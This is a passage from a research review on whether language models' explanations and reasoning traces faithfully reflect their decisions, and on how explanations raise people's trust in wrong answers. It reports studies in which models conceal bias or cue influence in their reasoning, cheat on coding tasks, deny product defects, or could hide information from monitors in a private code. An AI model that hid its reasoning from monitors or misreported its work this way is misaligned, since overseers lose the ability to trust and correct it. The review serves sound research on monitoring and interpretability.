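*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection, that hint tests depend on a weakness that disappears as models improve. When a model answers correctly despite the professor's hint, the test can't show whether its explanation would have mentioned the hint if the hint had changed the answer. Suppose a hint changes only 20 answers out of 1,000 and the model's explanations mention it in half of those cases. The margin of error on that 50% is about 22 percentage points. Those 20 are also likely to be unusual questions on which the model was already unsure. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

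The problem did not yet affect the models in Young's study. Hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers on average, with the highest rate in Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models. But the hints were blunt, and none of the 12 models was a leading commercial system. Tests that change ordinary facts about a case, such as an applicant's education, should remain useful for longer on those systems, because a competent model ought to respond to such facts.

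### Which features models misreport

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used changes of this kind to look for signs that models conceal social bias. Its main experiment, described earlier, recorded when an explanation left all five predictors wrong about the model's answer to a similar case. The researchers then asked which differences between the two cases made this more likely. For each feature they calculated

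relative risk = misleading rate when the feature changed / misleading rate when it stayed the same

A value of 1 means that changing the feature made no difference. When models predicted people's incomes, the values for race, sex and age were all about 1.0. Education and occupation had higher values, about 1.4 and 1.25 in the paper's main text but 1.60 and 1.29 in the accompanying figure. An appendix repeats 1.60 for education, so the higher pair is probably correct. If 7% of explanations were misleading when education stayed the same, a relative risk of 1.60 would mean that about 11% were misleading when it changed.

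The paper concludes that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, and were not trying to obscure social bias. This is only weak evidence against the fairwashing prediction that race and sex would be the most misreported features, because a model that ignores race has no reliance on it to conceal. On the income data, the features that most often changed the models' answers also tended to be the ones they misreported, so race may have scored 1.0 because it rarely affected an answer. A feature's influence can't fully explain its score, though. On records of breast cancer patients, the most influential feature, the degree of malignancy, had a neutral score, while radiation therapy scored 1.83.

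Explanations did worse on questions about social judgments. The researchers also tested a benchmark of stereotypes, which asks, for example, whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Explanations removed a net 9.4% of predictors' errors about Qwen3-32B and 2.9% about Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each model in the main experiment. In moral dilemmas that depended on people's social value, the relative risk was only about 1.1. These poor explanations could reflect concealment, or just judgments that are hard to put into words.

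*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found more direct evidence of concealment. The method uses one language model to change single concepts in a question, such as a person's identity, and estimates how much each concept affects another model's answers. It then compares these effects with those the second model's explanations imply. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer, so the problem was not limited to embarrassing influences.

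*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that models leave out of their reasoning when they decide on job, loan and university applications. In the hiring test, gender and race had statistically significant effects on some models' decisions, but the method did not count these effects as hidden because the models had mentioned the feature. However, a model could mention gender without admitting its influence, for example by writing that gender should play no part in the decision.

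The evidence so far confirms that rationales often omit decisive influences, but not that they omit embarrassing influences more often than others. A fair test would use only cases in which changing a single feature reversed the model's answer. Researchers could compare how often rationales mention race in cases where race was decisive with how often they mention education in cases where education was decisive. If race rarely changes the answers of existing models, researchers could train a model in which it does, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with a bail classifier whose bias they knew.

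## How explanations affect people's trust in wrong answers

In the study described in the previous section, the law students who approved of a racially biased bail model had read explanations designed to mislead them. People can also accept wrong outputs when nobody means to deceive them, and even when the explanation is completely accurate. Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust.

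A study of overreliance also has to measure how often people accept right answers, because someone who rejected every answer would never rely on the system too much but would get no benefit from it.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP and six used plots of a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model directly from its curves.

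The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. When the researchers asked how age related to income, only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

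Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the study's six problems. That average overstates how well they did, because two of the problems were almost direct questions. Ten people recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults in the data that the plots could have helped expose, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

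Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tools' real plots. The rest saw plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. The false plots made people less confident in the model but had no measurable effect on their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready to deploy, although only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in a plot of a single prediction.

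More experienced respondents were less willing to deploy the model. The plots often failed to make people suspicious, but neither part of the study had a group without explanations, so we can't tell whether people would have done better without them.

### A model that anyone could check

The data scientists were working with complicated plots, so a simpler explanation might have served them better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model that anyone could check by arithmetic. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from the model, which multiplied each feature by a fixed weight, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and added up the results. The experiment varied whether participants saw the weights or only the model's predictions, and whether the model had two features or eight.

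All participants saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. Showing the weights was a perfectly faithful explanation because the weights were the whole model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Participants would have made better estimates if they had followed either model more closely.

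The last two apartments in the experiment were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed where the error came from. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the weights also made worse estimates of its price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and much lower prices, produced the same pattern.

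The two-feature explanation would have scored high on simulatability, the measure used earlier to grade rationales. People can evidently learn to predict a model without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

### More agreement, whether right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will then improve their decisions.

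Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 15 of them. If the person always switches to the AI's answer, they get 15 right instead of five, without having to tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right on only ten, always switching doesn't improve their score.

Bansal and colleagues tested people on three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

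### Why explanations make people less critical

One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. A participant in Kaur and colleagues' study reasoned that SHAP "must be doing something right" because it was publicly available. Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. The content of the explanations still made some difference, since the rearranged plots lowered people's confidence in the model.

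Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may also accept an output because they don't have enough time or attention to check it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overwhelmed people and distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms.

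Prior belief is a third cause, because people can usually find a reason to accept what a plot shows. One of Kaur and colleagues' respondents thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit assets. Someone who invents a justification like this misses the chance to use the explanation to test the model.

### What this predicts for written reasons

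All three causes should be stronger for rationales than for LIME or SHAP, so rationales should make people accept wrong answers more often. Language models write like experts, and Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, structured answers and confident phrasing among the features that make the models seem authoritative. Checking an argument in prose takes longer than reading a bar chart and may require knowledge of the subject. Models also tend to agree with their users, so their reasons will often match what the reader already believes.

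Rationales might cause less overtrust than SHAP plots, because readers can notice when an argument contradicts itself or cites an invented fact, and a bar chart has no such errors to notice. A direct test would show people the same wrong answers with a SHAP plot, with a rationale, or with neither. The studies of language models described below compare rationales with bare answers or with other text, so they can show whether overtrust carries over to rationales, but not whether rationales cause more of it than SHAP plots do.

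Early evidence suggests that the same effect occurs with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. Bansal and colleagues had found this with an older kind of system.

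### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation by asking high school graduates to judge answers to difficult physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

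There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- R1's raw reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace, written by another model
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct
- arguments both for and against the answer

A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against, using only the question and R1's answer.

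The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers the group accepted, which together let us calculate the share of wrong answers it accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of right answers and had an accuracy of 53.8%, so they rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of wrong answers and accepted 53.3%. The table gives the results for all five groups, with the gap calculated before rounding.

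| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 61% | 8 |
| Summary of the trace | 52% | 65% | 12 |
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 76% | 21 |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 75% | 17 |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 68% | 21 |

(Another set of acceptance rates in the paper differs from these by about a point.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their sample is too small to support such strong wording. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, and probably larger because each person contributed four of those judgments. Compared with the answer alone, the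 one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points and the trace by two, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

The trace also seems to have been as informative as the arguments for and against. Both groups had an accuracy of 60.4% and accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. People who read traces accepted more answers than people who saw only the answer, but most of the extra ones were right.

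The paper's introduction also states that traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups.

The best-supported difference is between the two kinds of text V3 wrote, one-sided explanations and arguments for and against an answer. In an analysis that accounted for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanations. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But this was one of 15 comparisons in that analysis, and the difference was not statistically significant in a simpler comparison of the same two groups.

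Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the traces. V3 had no information about how R1 reached its answers, so the explanations people rated highest could have matched R1's reasoning only by luck. This result fits the worry that readers can't distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one.

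Traces that people found unhelpful may still have helped them judge the answers. Readers accepted 36% of the answers that came with such traces, compared with 87% when they found the trace helpful, and they judged correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56%. Readers may take a confusing trace as a sign that the model struggled. If so, a tidy summary could remove that sign, but this study is too small to tell.

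### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of whether readers notice bad reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some arguments sound and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They also varied the wording, from hedged phrases such as "it might be" to confident ones such as "it is evident that".

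People reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Readers often catch errors that are visible in the text, which supports the argument that prose gives them more to check. Catching these errors also lowered trust, which averaged 3.23 out of 7 for sound arguments, 2.33 for contradictory ones and 2.22 for those with invented details.

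Missing steps are a bigger problem, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common fault in unaltered arguments from six models. The hint tests described in the previous section involve an omission that should be even harder to notice. A careful reader may see that an argument skips a step, but the argument can look complete without any mention of the professor's suggestion.

The odds that people reported an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. If 66% of readers would report a fault when the wording is neutral, about 54% would report it when the wording is confident. Confident wording therefore made readers less critical, as the prediction about fluent text implied, but it did not measurably change how much they agreed with the model or trusted it.

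Ratings of agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that people trust the model because they share its verdict, regardless of how good its reasoning is. That would fit the role of prior belief, but the order of the questions could also explain the correlation. People were asked about errors first, and those who found one might then have lowered their ratings of both agreement and trust. Asking people for their own verdict before showing them the model's would help separate these explanations.

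### Conversations and bare answers

The strongest evidence that a language model's words make people accept wrong answers comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them and could change their answers. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for each time.

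The third experiment had 420 participants. The final question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always supported the wrong answer. About half of the participants discussed the question with the AI, while the others saw a single line saying that the wrong answer was correct, with no reasons. Of those who had the conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line.

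This was deliberate persuasion, and the AI could reply to objections, so an ordinary rationale would probably have less effect. The participants also differed from those in Palod and colleagues' study, most of whom had no answer of their own and accepted about half of the wrong answers even when shown no explanation. Explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers further among people who begin with a confident, correct answer.

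Across the four experiments, people resisted arguments for false answers somewhat better than arguments for true ones, but only if they felt sure of their original answer. When they were 90% confident, the AI persuaded them about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for a true answer than for a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually ask a language model about things they don't know, so they will often be unsure of their own answer.

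These studies suggest that Bansal and colleagues' main finding also applies to language model self-explanations: written reasons can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The size of the effect is uncertain for ordinary rationales and probably depends on how much the reader already knows. The stronger prediction, that rationales cause more overreliance than the older tools do, remains untested.

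### Feedback on earlier answers

The same experiment tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that is usually wrong. In the first four rounds of advice, the AI was either right every time or wrong every time. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each round, and the others received no feedback. The table shows how many people in the conversation groups then accepted the wrong answer to the final question.

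| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Feedback more than halved the success of an assistant with a bad record. Without feedback, people did not distinguish between the two assistants, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants estimated about the same error rate for an assistant that had always been wrong as for one that had been right half the time.

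The first row shows that feedback had a drawback, because it made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer from an assistant that had been right before. Averaged over the two records, about 44% of people accepted the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback therefore shifted people's trust towards the assistant with the better record without reducing acceptance of wrong answers overall.

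That shift is usually sensible, because past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy. But it doesn't protect people from the occasional errors of a system that is nearly always right, as the best current models are on many everyday questions. The bare one-line answers showed a similar pattern, persuading 25% of people after a good record and 6% after a bad one, which suggests that people learned how reliable the source was rather than how to judge its arguments.

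Feedback also has to overcome a high starting level of trust. In the fourth experiment, a language model persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had a track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory is often slow or unclear, and sometimes never comes. Someone who takes a model's career advice may never find out whether different advice would have been better.

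### Interface changes that may help

If people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort, making checking easier should help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment gives some support for this. Some participants saw a note pointing out apartments with unusual combinations of features. Among participants who didn't see the note, those who could see the model's weights were again worse at correcting its mistakes, but the note essentially eliminated this disadvantage. It saved people from having to find the cases that needed attention, but a system can add such notes only if it can recognise unusual cases.

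Asking people for their own answer first may also help. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 participants price every apartment before telling them there was a model. Participants who later saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than similar groups in the earlier experiments. This is weaker evidence because the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and no longer showed the unusual apartments last. The benefit may also be small for people who know too little to form a useful answer.

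Palod and colleagues report that in a study by Kim and colleagues, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's responses made people rely less on its incorrect answers. A source helps readers check an answer only if they open it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

Palod and colleagues cite one study in which various interventions reduced people's overreliance on language models but did not help them rely on the models more appropriately. In another study, which used an older kind of AI, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

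Showing people arguments for and against an answer could have a similar drawback. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they also accepted fewer right ones. Their accuracy was only about two points higher, which could easily be chance. More encouragingly, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. Reliably detecting a fall from 53% to 47% in the share of wrong answers accepted would take roughly 240 people per group, almost ten times as many as in this study.

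## Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike a LIME explanation, a reasoning trace can change the answer it accompanies. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. For example, a model that writes down a subtotal can use it in the next line.

Developers can also train a language model to explain itself better. Both differences could make rationales more faithful than the record of the older tools suggests.

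### Traces that do the work and traces that don't

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to add numbers step by step. For 264 + 964, it split 964 into 900 and 64, added 900 to 264 to get 1,164, then added 64 to get 1,228. If the model could have given 1,228 immediately, it did not need these steps, and they are a rationalisation of an answer that was already settled.

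The same model also had to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It added them in pairs, wrote down 181, 140, 79 and 92, and got 492. If a model can't add eight numbers in one step, it needs those subtotals, and an error in one of them would make the total wrong.

The two traces look alike, so a reader can't tell from the text which kind a trace is. A rationalising trace may still be accurate, since the model could have split 964 internally in the way it described. But if the trace didn't affect the answer, there is less reason to expect it to match the process that produced the answer.

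### Interfering with the trace

To find out whether a trace matters, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used four tests:

- They cut the trace short after a given sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, the missing sentences made no difference.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The original model then continued from the mistake and answered.
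- They replaced the trace with rows of dots, to see whether the model simply benefits from having more text to process before it answers.
- They had a model reword the trace, to see whether the original phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the corrupted trace to a wrong answer even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

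The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed after cut | Changed after mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
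| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended heavily on its traces for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. On logic problems, the traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy. Using dots in place of the traces did not improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the traces made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the traces.

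Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. The result shows more directly that larger models depend less on their traces, probably because they can solve more of the problems without them. A trace is most likely to affect the answer when the problem is hard for the model that writes it.

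Many traces from recent models still contain no single passage that has a large effect on the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. Only 15% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces about ethical disputes contained one, compared with 42% of the larger GPT-OSS-120B's traces on difficult science questions. The other traces may have influenced the answer through many smaller steps, which this count would miss.

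Inserted mistakes have a drawback that also affects LIME's altered inputs, because the model may react to the oddness of the new sentence. *LIFT* (2025) points out that cutting the trace largely avoids this. It measures the effect of step i and everything after it as

log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

If the answer has a probability of 0.90 after the whole trace and 0.30 when the trace stops before step 3, the measure is log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.1. The measure detects a drop in the answer's probability even when the model's most probable answer stays the same.

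### Blocking access to the question or the trace

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can leave the text alone and change what the network has access to. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block the answer's attention to the question or to the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses this to test whether the information behind an answer passes through the trace. It requires three properties of a faithful trace:

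- The trace is sufficient if someone who read only the trace could work out the answer.
- It is complete if the question adds no further information about the answer once the trace is known.
- It is necessary if changing the trace would change the answer.

(Completeness has a different meaning here from the one it had for SHAP, where it meant that the attributions add up to a fixed total.)

Sufficiency is measurable as the uncertainty that a separate model has about the answer after reading the trace. For the other two properties, the researchers compared the model's normal answer probabilities, p, with the probabilities after blocking, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

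D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum is over the possible answers, and D is zero if blocking changes nothing. Suppose a model normally gives option A a probability of 0.9 and option B 0.1. Without access to the trace, it gives each 0.5, so D is 0.37 and the trace was necessary. Without direct access to the question, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so D is only 0.04 and the trace was nearly complete.

Blocking does not entirely isolate the written words. The network had access to the question while it generated the trace, so its activations at those positions may hold information that is missing from the words. A trace could therefore pass as complete and still mislead a reader.

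The paper also uses gradients to estimate how much of the answer's sensitivity comes from the question and how much from the trace. The researchers checked all these measures on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and gradient measures, but the divergence measure of necessity reversed this ranking, as mentioned earlier.

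The researchers blame a bias in that measure. But acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, which they treat as a separate property from necessity. DeepSeek's answers may really have depended more on its traces, even though those traces left out the hint more often. The agreement of the other measures is also weak support, since with only two models a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

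### Corrections that never appear in the text

Sometimes a trace shows that it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one in which the model gives a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change, which researchers call silent error correction. If the other sides are 5 and 12, following the written steps would give 33, but the model answers 30, so it must have used some computation that it didn't write down.

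Barez and colleagues cite *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) for their claim that such errors are frequent in multi-step maths problems, but that paper's figures don't support "frequent". Among correct answers from five models, silent corrections appeared in at most 0.12% of school-level problems and between 0.44% and 2.07% of competition problems. Arcuschin and colleagues present this as a negative result, because the models had probably seen many of the problems in training and could have remembered the answers.

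A model that remembers an answer still bypasses the written steps, so those traces were unfaithful whatever the cause. But the rates are weak evidence about new problems. The five models were also built before it became common to train models to reason at length, and newer ones may behave differently.

A trace can also affect the answer and still be incomplete, as in the earlier case of the professor's suggestion. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that copies a false total of 32 from the triangle question into its last step. Changing that step might well change the answer, but the trace doesn't show where the number came from.

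### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues found clearer evidence of rationalising by asking the same comparison in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one trace it wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in one trace it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

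They tested 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general preference for yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The Claude figure represents only two pairs, but this strict criterion leaves out milder cases.

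Some of these traces may be more faithful than they look. If the wording of a question affects which release date a model recalls for a film, the trace may accurately report the date it used. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in the typical model, 52% of unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts, so differences in recall could explain about half. Another 18% changed the argument but kept the same facts, which recall can't explain. They could also partly predict the preference for yes or no from the model's activations before the trace began.

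### Training explanations to match decisions

Developers can also try to train these faults away. *Position* notes that training can make a model's behaviour match its description of itself either by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour. Changing the behaviour may be welcome if the description is of good conduct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the original model made its decisions.

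Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained a model on explanations written after the answer. For each multiple-choice question, the model gave an answer and wrote five explanations. The researchers scored each explanation much as CC-SHAP does, but they used LIME instead of SHAP and correlated the two rankings of the question's words. They then trained the model to prefer its best-scoring explanation to its worst.

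For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Showing the model only the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107. The gains carried over to other sets of questions but were small. The two rankings remained only loosely related, and any errors in LIME's output also affect the scores.

### Training models to report what they did

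According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded honest confessions regardless of how well the models did the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Separating the rewards makes sense because a model that cheated on a task then loses nothing by admitting it. With a single score for both, a model that confessed could lose the reward it gained by cheating. But an overseer needs few false reports as well as few missed cases. In Mehta's hint test, described earlier, instructions to report hints produced many apparent reports of hints that weren't there. Confessing misconduct also differs from explaining an ordinary decision, such as why an applicant didn't get a loan.

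*Split Personality Training* raises the further concern that training the same weights to answer and to confess could make the model worse at its main task. Its method instead trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly, and developers switch these off while the main model answers. This protects the answers, but does not establish whether the extra weights have access to the reasons behind them.

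Training can also target the trace itself. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turpin and colleagues that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% by teaching models to mention cues that encourage cheating. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that the study mostly tested cues similar to those used in training.

### Training traces to carry more information

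*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a training method that doesn't require examples of good explanations. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model's weights using signals from every part of its text, but the paper's most successful variant uses only the signals from the reasoning trace. This is meant to make the model improve its answers by improving its reasoning, and to discourage shortcuts from the question straight to the answer.

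The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It was as accurate as a normally trained model on ordinary problems and followed the hints about as often. But when it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its trace about 90% of the time, while the normally trained model mentioned hints less often as training went on. In a separate test on repairing computer programs, small models learned to cheat by memorising the expected outputs. The method made them write about the cheating more often but did not stop it.

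Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for being informative about the answer. For each question, the model writes several traces, each with its own answer, and the reward is

(1/length) × [log p(answer | question, own trace) − log (average of p(answer | question, trace) over all the traces)]

where length is the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average over all the traces, the bracket is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero. A model could earn rewards by inventing a private code, so the researchers also penalise changes in which answers follow a given trace.

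Training pressure on visible reasoning can also make it less informative. Anwar and colleagues tested whether their method could reverse this effect. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered a language model's ratings of how complete and readable the traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which GPT-OSS-120B had not been trained on, the method recovered only 24%.

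The benefits were less clear for models whose traces had not been damaged. On the ethical disputes, the share of traces with a passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, which could be due to chance. The average trace also grew from 33 sentences to 61, which made such passages harder to find.

Scores may also improve because the model's behaviour has changed. In one experiment, a customer-service model had learned to deny defects in its company's products. After the training, it denied them in 24.5% of relevant conversations, down from 55.6%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revealing a strategy from replacing it with another. Replacing deception with honesty is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model has got better at explaining the decisions it used to make.

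### Does a gain on one measure carry over?

Tests of faithfulness often disagree, so a model trained to do well on one might not improve on others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two sets of questions. They sampled several reasoning traces per question, scored them on one test, trained the model towards the best, then applied the other tests.

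Training on one of the four trace-editing tests improved the result on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About half would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other tests, so some of the gain carries over, but unreliably. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about one time in five, but the two tests may also conflict. A model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the trace changes, and on the rewording test by keeping its answer, so a model that becomes more sensitive to any edit will do better on the first and worse on the second.

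Sun and colleagues recommend training on the unlearning test described earlier, which makes a model forget single steps of its reasoning. This improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. But training on the trace-editing tests improved the unlearning result in 40 of 48 cases, so the unlearning test has only a slight advantage. The average gains were only 0.01 to 0.02, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy on the science questions also rose by six to eight percentage points, so the training changed more than faithfulness.

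Admoni and colleagues found that gains measured with LIME largely did not appear with a version of Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, as often as two random rankings would. Training a model to score well on one method therefore gives little reason to expect it to score well on the other.

Even a single test can leave it unclear whether training has helped. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe in their traces how a planted cue had affected them, and measured how often an automated monitor detected the influence. Some models would have given the cued answer anyway, and nobody can tell in which cases. Suppose 50% of answers match the cue when it is present and 20% when it is absent. The cue then caused at least 60% of the matching answers. If it caused exactly 60%, and the monitor flags 60% of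 all matching answers, the monitor may have flagged anywhere from a third to all of the answers the cue caused.

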